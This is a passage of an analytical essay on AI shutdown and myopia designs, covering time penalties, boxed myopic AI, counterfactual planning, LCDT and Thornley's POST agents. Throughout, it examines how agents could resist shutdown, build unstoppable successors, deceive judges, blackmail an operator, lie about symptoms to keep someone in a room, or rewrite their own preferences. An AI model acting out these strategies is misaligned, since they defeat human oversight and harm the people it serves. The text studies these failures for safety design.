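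Linsefors wanted a restraint that doesn't depend on human values. She argued that it is almost impossible to define "changing the world too much" without them, because the world can change in so many ways, whereas time can only be longer or shorter. One commenter doubted that impact penalties need values as an input. Linsefors let the agent choose T because designers don't know in advance when extra effort will stop making much difference.

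### How long an agent runs when time has a price

An agent that stops immediately gets at least Umin, the lowest possible utility. An agent that runs until T gets at most Umax − λT. It therefore never chooses to run for longer than

(Umax − Umin)/λ.

Suppose the broomstick's utility after T minutes of work is 1 − exp(−T/10), minus a time penalty of 0.01 a minute. Before the penalty, every ten minutes of work closes about 63 per cent of the remaining gap to 1, and one more minute adds about exp(−T/10)/10. The broomstick stops when this gain falls to 0.01, at T = 10 × ln 10, or about 23 minutes. By then it has gained 0.9 from the work and incurred a penalty of 0.23. The formula allows a maximum of 100 minutes.

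The table repeats this calculation for other prices. None of the figures comes from Linsefors. The last column is for an alternative plan, seizing the village's water supply, which achieves nothing until it succeeds and then raises utility to 1. The column shows how quickly the plan has to succeed for the broomstick to prefer it to ordinary pouring.

| Price per minute | T the broomstick chooses | Longest possible run | Seizing the water pays if it takes less than |
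|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 0.01 | 23 minutes | 100 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 0.001 | 46 minutes | About 17 hours | 56 minutes |
| 0.0001 | 69 minutes | About 7 days | 79 minutes |

A commenter asked how anyone would set λ safely. If λ is too high, the broomstick does nothing. If it is too low, the result is less bad than the third column suggests, because dividing λ by ten gives the drastic scheme only another 23 minutes. But this depends on ordinary pouring going well. If Mickey hides the bucket, pouring earns nothing, and the broomstick will consider any scheme that fits within the longest possible run.

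The same commenter pointed out that the agent still searches for the best combination of plan and finishing time, so it optimizes as hard as before. The penalty for each minute also rewards haste, so a broomstick would break down a door rather than look for the key.

On its own, the penalty solves neither the successor problem nor the clock problem, since nothing after T affects the score.

The designers could replace U(T) with Armstrong's reward for past achievements, which could be defined to stop at T. The broomstick would then earn its reward as it filled the cauldron, so it would have no use for a helper to guard the cauldron until T. It still wouldn't care whether its other helpers stopped.

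### Paying the agent to be off

Linsefors didn't want a powerful agent to sit around after T with no goal, so she added a term to its objective:

U(T) − λT + P(the AI is off at T).

She defined the AI as "off" at T if a person from the start of the run, shown the state of the world at T, would agree that the AI and all its subagents and successors are off. The AI gains nothing by winning over the people alive at T, because the judge is from the start of the run.

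Unlike a plain deadline, this term gives the agent a reason to stop its successors, but only those the judge would notice. If the judge checks only whether a helper is running, the agent has no reason to disable one that is off at 1 pm but set to turn back on at 1:05. Linsefors also proposed a stricter version, in which the judge must agree that the world is not significantly worse, or in greater danger, than it was at the start. A careful judge would count the scheduled restart as a danger. She said she knew of no good objective definition of "off" and would have preferred one that didn't rely on people's ability to judge or on the AI's ability to model people.

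Armstrong noted that an AI normally has an incentive to fool its judges, but thought that an AI short of time might be honest because deception would take longer. He also suggested making the AI indifferent to the verdict in advance. That would remove its motive to deceive, but it is hard to see why the AI would then switch off its helpers.

The new term also helps with the clock. Consider a broomstick that thinks T has probably passed. Only the worlds where T is still ahead affect its choice, as before, but in those worlds it now has to be off when T arrives. Let g be what another minute's work adds to U, and let h be the probability that T arrives during that minute, given that it is still ahead. The broomstick switches off when

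h > g.

If another bucket adds 0.0002 and T could come at any point in the next hour, h is about 0.017 and the broomstick stops. It would keep pouring only if it estimated the clock error at about a week, which would make h about 0.0001. (This derivation is not in Linsefors's post.) The improvement also weakens the limit on the run. Being off is worth up to 1, so in the earlier example an agent that has trouble switching itself off might take up to 200 minutes for the whole job instead of 100.

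The newcomer to LessWrong who proposed the one-day money-making agent also wanted to reward it for shutting down. The reward would fall over time, very slowly at first so that the agent wouldn't rush to switch itself off, and much faster after perhaps a month. The agent would have its own off switch, which other people would find hard to block.

With this design, the agent loses some of its shutdown reward by stopping late. Suppose the agent could make 10 dollars in the next hour if the deadline hasn't passed, and that an hour's delay reduces the shutdown reward by d dollars. It carries on when p × 10 is more than d, where p is again the probability that the deadline is still ahead. If the reward falls by a cent an hour at first, the agent stops only when p is below 0.001. If the reward falls by 5 dollars an hour a month later, the agent stops once p is below 0.5. The slow initial decline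 keeps the agent from rushing to shut down, but it also makes the agent slow to stop just after the deadline.

Better evidence about the time would make up for this. The newcomer imagined launching a space probe ten years in advance with a secret cryptographic key. The probe broadcasts the time and signs each message with the key, which no one else holds. The agent accepts only messages with a valid signature, which it can check without the key. The newcomer argued that an agent slightly more capable than a person would see that chasing the probe or breaking the cryptography would take far too long, and that its shutdown reward would shrink in the meantime.

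The signatures prevent the deception that the broomstick had to allow for when all its clocks read 1:30, because nobody can produce a signed 1:30 message at 12:50. But anyone who records the 12:50 message can replay it at 1:30 to make the time seem earlier than it is. And if the agent's day lasts until it receives a late enough message, it can prolong the day by covering its own aerial instead of chasing the probe.

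Readers worried more about the length of the day than about the clock. One considered what would happen if an agent's horizon were gradually shortened. An agent with good goals gets worse at first, because it starts to waste resources that would have been valuable later. Eventually its horizon is so short that it can't do much harm and is fairly easy to control. The turning point depends on how capable the agent is, and for a very capable one even a few seconds might be too long. The shutdown reward doesn't help with this or with successors, since it rewards the agent for its own shutdown, and a helper can keep trading without reducing that reward.

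### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) proposes a design called Boxed Myopic AI, in which a door opening, rather than a clock, ends the task. The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step the AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a set number of steps. If the operator presses a button to leave early, the computer gives the AI a reward of 0 for every remaining step, and then the door opens. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode. The AI chooses its actions to maximise its reward in the current episode only.

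A broomstick with a 1 pm deadline can act on the whole village until then. The AI in the room can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then its rewards for the episode are final, so it can't use any power it might gain outside to earn more reward.

This arrangement also avoids the clock problem. The AI doesn't have to work out whether the episode is over, because the computer stops prompting it for actions when the episode ends. The AI also remains in a sealed room even if it misjudges how much time is left.

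The sealed room also greatly reduces the incentive to create successor agents. In Cohen's forum thread *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a reader asked whether a debate between two AI systems, with a human judge, would be safe in the same sense. Cohen said it would not, because without a sealed room either debater would have an incentive to get the judge to build another agent. That agent would take over the world, replace the judge and settle the debate in that debater's favour. Inside the room this plan is useless, because nobody can build the new agent until the debate is over.

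The AI still has no reason to avoid causing harm outside the room. Wei Dai, one of the prize winners, worried that the AI might teach the operator a new view of the world because it implies being generous with rewards, and that the operator might then leave the room and spread it. Cohen thought disasters were unlikely when nothing was trying to cause them. That is a good answer to the fear that the AI would cause human extinction by accident, but a weaker answer to Dai's worry, since an idea chosen to persuade one person will often persuade others.

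Cohen and colleagues also considered blackmail, in which the AI threatens to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. The AI would have no reason to call off the threat later. Cohen and colleagues didn't think this was very dangerous, because the AI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing.

The AI also has a reason to keep the operator in the room. In Dai's example, an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, the AI earns more reward by saying no, because it receives nothing for the rest of the episode if the operator rushes to hospital. In an invented case with ten steps left and a reward of 0.8 per step, keeping the operator in the room earns 8, while a truthful answer earns the full reward of 1 once. A limit on the length of the episode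 caps what the AI can gain by making the operator stay.

Dai and Paul Christiano also objected that the AI is rewarded for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen replied that people could safely experiment until the answers improved, for example by asking for a research proposal in one episode and for the best argument against it in the next. Dai responded that the second answer might be misleading too, so the operator would need a third episode to check it, and so on through a rapidly branching tree of arguments. Christiano expected anyone who relied on such a system to fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers.

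### What the theorem about the room proves

The argument so far rests on the AI knowing how the room works, but it has to learn this from experience. It might conclude that its reward is whatever the operator types, or that its reward is whatever the computer's memory holds. Both theories give the same reward as long as nobody tampers with the memory, so experience may never show which is right. An AI that believed the second theory might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changed the memory, raising the reward for an episode that had already ended. This is a practical version of the time travel that Armstrong worried about.

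Cohen and colleagues therefore made the AI favour theories in which the outside world stands still during an episode. Each theory is a program that predicts observations and rewards. Between episodes the program can use unlimited memory, but during an episode it has only a fixed number of cells, ℓ. The AI's initial confidence in the program is proportional to

β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1.

If β is one half, a program that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. If a theory makes this episode's reward depend on what the AI's actions cause outside, its program has to compute those outside events before the episode ends, which should take more cells. At the start of each episode, the AI picks the most probable theory and plans using only that one.

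Cohen and colleagues call a theory benign if an episode's rewards don't depend on any outside events that the AI's actions in that episode caused. Their theorem is that as β approaches 0, the probability that the AI eventually uses only benign theories approaches 1. It rests on the following assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the theories that the AI considers, and the true behaviour of its human mentor is among the behaviours it considers. The mentor is a second person who chooses the AI's actions in some episodes so that it can learn from them.
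- Any sufficiently accurate theory that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. To support it, Cohen and colleagues examined programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, and found that programs for larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but applying it to theories of the whole world is a large extrapolation.

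They also proved that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while asking the mentor for help less and less often. But to satisfy the first assumption, the AI has to consider an enormous number of theories, each of which may simulate the entire world, so nobody could run it.

Under the theorem, the AI is only guaranteed to be safe eventually, with no date by which this must happen. An earlier version of the design penalised slow theories instead of theories that needed a lot of memory. Christiano noticed that a theory could escape the penalty if its predictions were computed in advance and stored in a table. He estimated that the penalty would have had no effect until the number of episodes passed a figure too large to write out. The theorem for that version still held, because it applied only in the limit. Cohen accepted the criticism and changed the design.

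Cohen and colleagues offer an informal argument for the period before the limit. The mentor can easily teach the AI that rewards stop when the door opens, and the AI, which never sees the outside world, should learn this long before it knows enough about that world to make elaborate plans there. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, still describes its claims about this period as informal. The argument is plausible for an AI that starts out knowing nothing, but it would not apply to one that had already read a great deal about the world before being put in the room.

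### Planning in a deliberately wrong model

The theorem about the room depends on the AI's picture of the world becoming accurate. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, used inaccuracy as a safety feature. At every step, Holtman's agents build a model of the world from what they have learned, find the best plan inside that model, and take the plan's first action in the real world. The designers deliberately make the model wrong in specific ways.

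Holtman's short time horizon agent plans with a model that ends after N steps, but it builds a new model at each step, so it can keep acting forever. It never starts a plan that pays off only after more than N steps, which makes its actions easier for people to interpret. Mistakes in its reward function about the distant future do no immediate harm. Holtman adds that if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short planning horizon.

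This is a sliding horizon, which normally gives an agent a reason to replace itself. Holtman's agent has no such reason because its model of its own future is wrong. The model contains one plan for all N steps and doesn't predict how the real agent will replan as it goes along. In the earlier example with a reward of 1 at step 2 and a reward of 3 at step 3, the agent at step 1 expects to take the 1, so it has no reason to change its future behavior. At step 2 it waits for the 3 instead. An agent that could predict this switch would have had a reason to prevent it.

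A forum commenter suggested that such a short-sighted agent could be made useful if people scored each possible action by how good it looks for the long run. The agent could then choose the action with the best score, and the planning would be in the scores. But the commenter warned that a system trained to predict these scores may have to learn to plan ahead to predict them well.

Holtman's paper also describes an agent with a timer. After a set number of steps, Tmax, the real agent switches permanently to doing nothing. A stop button has the same effect, and so does an automatic check that trips if the agent expects to achieve more than a set amount. Holtman leaves all three out of the model. In the model, the agent keeps running after Tmax, so it sees no benefit in tampering with the timer.

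This timer is an off switch, unlike a deadline in a utility function. It works regardless of what the agent believes about the time, so it has no clock problem. But the agent plans for time that it won't have. A broomstick with this timer, asked to pour as many buckets as it can, might start digging the three-hour channel from the river at noon and stop at 1 pm with a third of a channel and no water. Designers could avoid this by combining the timer with a short horizon. A broomstick that looked one minute ahead would pour until 1 pm and then stop.

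An agent can still have reasons to interfere with these controls. In Holtman's example, an agent considers threatening people to make them produce paperclips. The agent may correctly predict that the threats will work better if it first blocks access to the stop button. It might also damage a control by accident, either because its model has an unintended error or because it tries a random action to learn.

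Successors are a bigger problem. Holtman expects the agent to leave the timer and the other controls out of any subagent it builds, because they would not help the subagent earn reward in the model. With the timer alone, the agent has an incentive to build a subagent that lasts, as any agent does when the limit covers only its own running time. With a short horizon, the agent is instead indifferent to anything more than N steps away. The check on expected achievement counts the agent and its subagents together, and may stop the agent before it finishes building a very powerful subagent. If the subagent is already running when the check triggers, only the agent stops. Holtman says the general problem of stopping subagents is unsolved.

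### Restricting how the agent reasons

Xu and Hubinger's "dumb decision theory" keeps the agent's objective unchanged but rules out some of the ways the agent could reason about it. *Open Problems with Myopia* lists five requirements for the theory and compares them with causal decision theory.

| Requirement | Does causal decision theory meet it? |
|---|---|
| The agent always defects against copies of itself | Yes |
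| It tries to cheat on deals with agents it can only reason about, such as its predecessors, and can't bind itself in advance | Yes |
| It never wonders which agent it is or where in time it is | Possibly |
| It never makes a sacrifice because some other version of events would have gone better for an agent that makes it | Yes |
| It never becomes an agent that breaks these rules, and never builds one | No |

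The third requirement would address the clock problem by making the agent certain of what time it is. The broomstick would treat one clock as correct and stop when that clock passed 1 pm. If the clock was twenty minutes slow, the broomstick would work until 1:20.

Causal decision theory fails the last requirement because of cases like Newcomb's problem. In the usual version, a very reliable predictor offers a player an open box containing 1,000 dollars and a closed box. The closed box contains a million dollars if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. A causal agent takes both boxes, since its choice can't change what is already inside, and it leaves with 1,000 dollars. But if a causal agent hears about the game the day before the predictor examines it, it can cause the predictor to put the million in by rewriting itself to take only the closed box.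 The change is worth 999,000 dollars by the agent's own standard, so it makes the change and stops being a causal agent.

Even an agent that met the last requirement could build successors that outlast its deadline. The requirement covers how a successor makes decisions, which Xu and Hubinger treat as separate from how far ahead it looks. A successor that defects against its copies and is always certain of the time can still pour water for ever. To prevent this, the designers would also have to forbid successors with longer horizons, which again raises Armstrong's question of what counts as a successor.

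*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a follow-up to the idea, replaces the list with a single false belief, that the agent's actions can't influence the decisions of any other agent, including its own later self. The agent otherwise reasons causally. In a diagram of causes and effects, the belief cuts the last link in every path from the agent's present decision to another decision. The agent expects those other decisions to follow some fixed pattern whatever it does.

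One test case in the post is an agent that doesn't know whether it is in training or in use. At each moment it can cooperate or defect. If it defects in training, it gets 1 and its overseers stop it. If it defects in use, it gets 4. If it cooperates, it moves on to the next moment and forgets where it was. It gets nothing if it never defects. Suppose the agent has to pick one probability of cooperating for the whole run. Its best choice is 3/8 with one moment of training and one of use, and about 3/4 with one of training and nine of use. (These probabilities are not in the post.) An agent that expects a long time in use therefore cooperates in training most of the time. An LCDT agent believes that nothing it does in training can affect its overseers, so it counts only the moments in use and always defects. This lets the overseers catch it in training, as they want to.

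The false belief also removes most of the motive to build successors. If the broomstick is convinced that it can't affect what a helper decides, it sees no benefit in making one. For the same reason, an LCDT agent doesn't care whether it rewrites itself, and the post assumes that it will then do nothing because that takes the least effort.

The drawback is that the agent can't deliberately work with people. It would not ask someone to open a door, because it believes asking makes no difference. Holtman pointed out in the comments that the agent would completely ignore any rewards that a person decides. The post suggests using such agents to simulate what a person or a group of people would say, a task that doesn't require influencing anyone.

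LCDT also allows some long-term plans. An LCDT agent could lay the foundations of a paperclip factory today if it expected its later self to keep building whatever happened, provided that the work's effect on the result didn't depend on another agent's decision. Holtman didn't think that LCDT would remove every incentive to deceive, and considered a short horizon or a very steep discount about as useful and as imperfect.

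The method also works only if the agent's model of the world labels every agent as an agent. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* acknowledges that the guarantees disappear if the model represents a person as a collection of parts that are not themselves agents. Similarly, an agent that classed its helpers as machinery would believe it could control them, and would build them as readily as it would without the method.

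## Agents with no preference about how long they run

A deadline doesn't stop an agent from resisting early shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes having no deadline. People would decide when to switch the agent off, and designers would train it to have no preference about when that happens. Thornley intends this as a third line of defence, in case training produces neither an agent that always does what people want nor one that is reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

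Thornley's proposal and a time limit guard against different dangers. Designers set a time limit to make slow plans worthless to the agent. Thornley's agent can still invest for years, and nothing in its preferences rules out a slow and harmful plan. The hope is that it won't resist if someone tries to shut it down before the plan is finished.

### Gaps in an agent's preferences

A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before the shutdown signal arrives. Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), has two parts:

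- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. A broomstick that satisfies POST always chooses sixty buckets over fifty when both runs last an hour. It chooses at random between fifty buckets in a one-hour run and five hundred, or even five million, in a two-hour run.

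This is different from being indifferent, because an indifferent agent would prefer either option as soon as it improved. *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley's earlier account of the proposal, gives the example of two envelopes that each contain three dollars. If someone adds a dollar to one of them, you want that one. But you might have no preference between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown, and still have none if the clown's salary rose by a dollar. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and an agent with any such gaps has incomplete preferences. A large enough raise would give most people a preference between the two careers, but POST requires gaps that remain however much either option improves.

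Indifference between short and long runs wouldn't be enough to make an agent neutral about how long it runs. Suppose a money-making agent prefers a long run that earns 2 dollars to a long run that earns 1. If it is indifferent between some short run and the 1-dollar long run, it must prefer the 2-dollar long run to the short one, which gives it a reason to delay shutdown. If it is indifferent between the short run and the 2-dollar long run, it must prefer the short run to the 1-dollar long run, which gives it a reason to hasten shutdown. Without gaps in its preferences, a useful agent can be neutral about how long it runs in only a few exactly balanced cases.

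No single utility function can describe an agent with preferential gaps. Such an agent can prefer one short run to another yet have no preference between either of them and a longer run, so a single function would have to give the longer run two different utilities. A POST-agent, which has preferences only between runs of the same length, therefore needs a separate utility function for each length. Thornley proposes to train agents to have these gaps by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. This method has worked on small simulated agents.

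### From POST to Neutrality+

Agents in the real world choose between lotteries, which are sets of possible trajectories with their probabilities. If an agent instead saw leaving the off switch alone as a short trajectory and disabling it as a long one, POST would make it choose between them at random and so would give no protection. This worry is natural because *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes randomising among the available lengths as the behaviour designers want from POST-agents.

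Thornley replies that a competent agent never faces such a choice. Disabling the switch might fail, and people might decide not to use it, so both options give some probability to both lengths. Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths, even if one puts 99 per cent on the short run and the other 1 per cent. POST allows preferences between such lotteries. The proposal therefore depends on the agent following Cromwell's rule and never being completely certain, which is also why the broomstick kept pouring after 1 pm. A crude planning program might still choose at random if it was certain that it would survive by disabling the switch and be shut down otherwise.

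Thornley then extends POST to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. Designers could train for this directly, but Thornley also derives it from three conditions on competent agents. One condition is that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Combined with POST, this rules out preferences between lotteries with no lengths in common.

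The other two conditions deal with lotteries that share some lengths but not all. One requires that an agent's preferences never form a cycle. The other requires that if the agent has any preferences between such lotteries, it has them in the clearest cases. Thornley constructs six lotteries over three equally likely situations. Each lottery gives a better run than the next one in two situations, where both runs have the same length, and a run of a different length in the third. If the agent preferred each lottery to the next for this reason, it would also prefer the sixth to the first, which would complete a cycle. The first condition rules this out, so by the second the agent has no preferences between lotteries that share only some lengths.

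Thornley then adds that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. Suppose a shop gives you a free ice cream and picks the flavour by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference between any of the flavours, you won't pay the assistant a dollar to bias the wheel. Applied to run lengths, this principle gives a condition called Neutrality, under which an agent always chooses X over a same-length lottery Y if X is at least as good given every possible length and better given at least one.

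Resisting shutdown uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal. Some way of allowing shutdown may therefore be at least as good as resisting for every length of run, and better for at least one. If so, the agent won't resist. This also assumes that the agent never picks an option when it prefers another available one.

Neutrality gives no answer when one plan is better in short runs and another in long runs. To cover these cases, Thornley adds four conditions:

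- Among lotteries over runs of one length, the agent's preferences obey the standard axioms of expected utility. For each length i, this gives a utility function uᵢ.
- Designers fix how much utility at one length counts against utility at another by training the agent to be indifferent between certain fifty-fifty gambles. One gamble might add a dollar if the run is short, and the other might add a dollar if it is long.
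- Weak preferences are transitive. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- If the agent is indifferent between two lotteries with the same probabilities of each length, mixing both with the same third lottery leaves it indifferent, and the reverse also holds.

These conditions and Neutrality together imply Neutrality+. For same-length lotteries X and Y with finitely many possible lengths, the agent always chooses X if

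the sum over i of uᵢ(Xᵢ) > the sum over i of uᵢ(Yᵢ),

where Xᵢ is what X offers given that the run has length i. An ordinary agent would multiply each term by the probability of that length under the plan. Neutrality+ leaves those probabilities out.

One of Thornley's examples shows how the proof works. An agent can exploit an opportunity, which earns 1 dollar however long the run lasts, or invest, which earns nothing in a short run and 3 dollars in a long one. Neither is better at both lengths. But the trained exchange rate makes the agent indifferent to moving 1.50 dollars of the investment's payoff from the long run to the short run. The investment then earns 1.50 at either length, which beats exploiting at both, so the agent invests. (The proof makes such transfers in small steps.)

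### A worked choice

In another example, the agent leaves the off switch alone under Plan A, and the run has a 90 per cent chance of being short. Under Plan B, the agent uses a tenth of its output to make an early shutdown unlikely.

| | Utility if the run is short | Utility if the run is long | Chance of a short run | Ordinary expected utility | Sum used by Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
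| Plan A | 1 | 10 | 90 per cent | 1.9 | 11 |
| Plan B | 0.9 | 9 | 10 per cent | 8.19 | 9.9 |

Ordinary expected utility favours B because a long run is worth much more than a short one. Neutrality+ favours A because A is better at each length. The sums count both lengths equally, but any other exchange rate between them would also favour A.

The agent leaves the off switch alone only because Plan B takes a little more effort. Without that difference, the two plans would be equally good at each length and the agent would have no reason to choose A. When an agent with a deadline chose between successors, a similarly small difference in effort favoured the successor that never stopped.

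Thornley originally used a condition called timestep dominance. One lottery timestep-dominates another if it gives at least as much expected total utility given shutdown at each step, and more given shutdown at some step. The agent must prefer the dominating lottery, so it chooses A. For all other cases, Thornley tentatively suggested ordinary expected utility, which could bring back a reason to resist. Suppose Plan C also makes a short run only 10 per cent likely, and yields 1.1 in a short run and 9 in a long one. Neither A nor C dominates the other, and C's ordinary expected utility is 8.21, so the agent would choose C. Neutrality+ still chooses A, by 11 to 10.1. (Plan C is not Thornley's.)

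### What the agent does with its beliefs about time

An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ can have accurate beliefs about how long it will probably run, but it behaves as though it can't change those probabilities. Thornley compares it to a person who is certain that nothing they do will affect their chance of dying at each moment. Such a person would still save money and go to work, but wouldn't bother trying to survive.

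Thornley thinks this approach has an advantage over designs that rely on false beliefs, such as a belief that shutdown is impossible. An agent with such a belief might discover the truth, or revise its other beliefs to protect the false one, for example by inventing laws of physics under which shutdown can't happen.

An agent with no deadline can't be unsure whether its deadline has passed, so the clock problem doesn't arise in its original form. The agent stops when someone switches it off. It may still be unsure how long it has been running, which affects how much it expects to achieve in a run of a given length, but it gains nothing from making the run longer.

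However, an agent that ignores these probabilities can plan badly. Designers can choose exchange rates that make it plan as if early shutdown were likely or unlikely, but those rates stay the same when the agent learns more about when it will be shut down. Suppose the rates make the broomstick behave as though it will probably run all day. If Mickey announces at noon that he will switch it off at 1 pm, it may still start digging the three-hour channel from the river. Thornley criticises designs by Armstrong and Holtman because their agents make long-term investments even when they will almost certainly be shut down before they see the results. Neutrality+ can have the same fault if the exchange rates don't match the actual chance of early shutdown.

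Beliefs about time can also affect the agent in a less obvious way, because it ignores how likely a long run is but still considers what a long run would imply about the world. In a case that Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt suggested to Thornley, a paperclip-making agent thinks that if it resists shutdown and survives, it must be powerful, and a powerful agent can make a lot of paperclips.

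| | Paperclips if the run is short | Paperclips if the run is long | Chance of a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10 per cent |
| Resist with many resources | 0 | 10 | 90 per cent |
| Resist with few resources | 0 | 11 | 10.01 per cent |

Neutrality gives no preference between the first two rows, because each is better at one length. Neutrality+ with equal exchange rates favours resisting, by 10 to 4. (The sums are not in the paper.) Thornley's main reply is that the agent would prefer the third row, a feeble attempt to resist, because surviving after one is even stronger evidence of power. Such an attempt will almost certainly fail. Thornley also expects that surviving after allowing shutdown would be good news, because it would suggest that people approve of what the agent is doing. Both effects should weaken as the agent learns how powerful it is and what people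 will allow.

The reply works only if weak attempts to resist shutdown fail. If an agent could disable its off switch with one short command, even the attempt that took the least effort might succeed. People would have to make resisting take a lot of effort, as Thornley recommends.

### Successors without the property

An agent with no preference about how long it runs has one less reason to build dangerous successors. It wouldn't build a guard that only kept people away from its off switch, because the guard would use resources and only make long runs more likely, which the agent doesn't value. But agents also build helpers to get more work done, and those helpers might resist shutdown themselves.

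Part of Thornley's argument is that faithful copies, which would also be neutral, are easy to make, while altered copies are hard to make. Thornley adds that people could watch for and train against the building of non-neutral agents more easily than every kind of shutdown resistance. That seems right, because resistance can be a threat, a lie, a hidden copy or a blocked power supply, while building a new agent usually leaves traces such as a training run. But overseers would still have to recognise a successor, which is the difficulty Armstrong raised.

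In an online discussion of the proposal, a reader asked whether such agents could be made to avoid building successors that resist shutdown. The respondent conceded that it is hard to ensure that an agent always prefers successors people can shut down, but argued that a POST-agent won't spend resources to hide what it builds, since the benefit of secrecy is a lower chance of early shutdown. In a similar example in Thornley's paper, an agent can build a robot secretly for 1 dollar or openly for 50 cents. Building it openly raises the chance of immediate shutdown from 1 to 99 per cent. The agent still builds it openly, because that leaves it better off in every run that lasts long enough for the money to matter.

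Another reader found a gap in this reply. POST makes an agent neutral only about its own shutdown, and it still avoids other setbacks. In one of Thornley's examples, a rubbish-collecting robot that knows when people will shut it down waits for a break in the traffic, because being hit by a car would reduce what it can do in a run of the same length. People might also set an agent back without shutting it down. If they would destroy its drone but leave the agent running, it would do better in a run of the same length by hiding the drone. The reply in the discussion was that people who saw an agent building something dangerous would probably just shut the agent down. That seems likely for an armed drone, but a company that found a stray helper program might well delete the program and keep the agent that wrote it, which would give the agent a reason to hide the next one.

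A larger problem arises if the agent values what happens after its own shutdown. Suppose a paperclip maker also counts paperclips made after people switch it off. A helper that nobody can stop will then add to the maker's total however long the maker runs. If, for every run length, the helper adds more paperclips than the maker gives up by building it, Neutrality requires the maker to build it.

Thornley recognised this in the earlier account and concluded that designers would need to train the agent not to care about anything after its own shutdown. Such an agent would have little reason to prefer unstoppable helpers to stoppable ones, because the two kinds mainly behave differently once people want them to stop, and by then the agent expects to be shut down soon itself.

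But this brings back a deadline, which is now whenever the agent's own run ends. The agent again has no reason to pass the property on, and it may choose which helper to build based on a small saving. Thornley therefore expected that designers would also have to train agents to build only successors that accept correction, as a goal in itself. An agent that doesn't mind early shutdown should have less reason to resist this training or fake its result. Thornley was still uncertain about much of this argument.

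### Building a robot before the news arrives

In one kind of case, Neutrality+ favours a successor that resists shutdown. Thornley adapts an example from earlier work on the shutdown problem, in which a money-making agent is about to see the result of a coin toss. If the result is bad, the agent will have a long run and earn 2 dollars in total. If the result is good, people will probably shut it down early, after it has earned 2 dollars, but if it has a long run it will earn 5. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist the early shutdown if the result is good.

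| | Average earnings if the run is short | Average earnings if the run is long |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | 2 | 2.50 |
| Free robot | 2 | 3.33 |
| Robot costing 1 dollar | 1 | 2.33 |

The robot doesn't change what the agent earns for any given coin result and run length. It raises the average earnings of long runs only because a larger share of them now follow good news. This is called "managing the news", and an agent that follows Neutrality+ does it by preferring the free robot.

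The agent doesn't build the robot if it costs 1 dollar. Thornley's numbers imply a break-even cost of about 42 cents with equal exchange rates. Thornley expects such commitments to cost enough to deter agents, and expects people to spot the cheapest ones easily. If an agent does find cheap, secret commitments, the most attractive would be a commitment to shut itself down immediately after any news but the very best, which is fairly harmless.

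The argument about cost is weaker when the stakes are high. If every payoff in the example were a million times larger, the break-even cost would rise to about 420,000 dollars, but the robot might cost no more to build.

### Whether an agent would keep the property

Thornley points out that an agent's usual reason to protect its goal doesn't extend to protecting a lack of preference. If an agent has no preference between short and long runs, it isn't clear what it would lose by acquiring one.

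An agent might seem to gain by closing its preference gaps, because gaps can expose it to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose a POST-agent has a long run worth 5 dollars. Someone offers to swap it for a short run, and the agent might accept, since it has no preference between runs of different lengths. If it is then offered a long run worth 4 dollars in exchange for the short run, it might accept again, and it would have lost a dollar. An agent that foresaw this might close its gaps to prevent it.

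Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. After giving up the 5-dollar run, it refuses the 4-dollar one. Some philosophers call this irrational because the agent's choice depends on what it turned down earlier. Thornley replies that designers need only an agent that can follow such a policy, whether or not philosophers consider it rational.

The earlier account concedes that agents following a policy like this act as if they were gradually closing the gaps in their preferences, and that after a wide enough variety of choices they would behave like agents with complete preferences. Thornley left open how serious this would be.

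Thornley tentatively replied to the point about goal preservation that closing a gap uses resources, so it lowers expected utility at some length. The agent gains only a preference between lengths, which doesn't help it do better at any given length. An agent that follows timestep dominance would therefore leave the gaps alone.

The coin-toss example is a counterexample to the second step. Before the toss, the agent does better in long runs if its later self will resist shutdown after good news. After the toss, it won't use resources to resist. It could therefore gain by rewriting its preferences before the toss instead of building a robot, much as the agent with a sliding horizon gained by replacing itself. An agent with a fixed deadline has no such motive to rewrite its preferences.

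Thornley acknowledges this risk in the later paper. Neutral agents violate the Independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third one never reverses a preference between them. That exposes them to other money pumps, and they might change their preferences in response. (It also puts them outside the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, which covers agents that maximise expected utility.) Thornley replies, much as for the robot, that the change would be difficult and costly, that people would probably notice it, and that the most likely change is for the agent to shut itself down after most kinds of news. These are reasonable expectations for an agent that would have to retrain itself under supervision, but they are less reassuring if the agent can edit its own program as freely as the agents in the 2016 model could.

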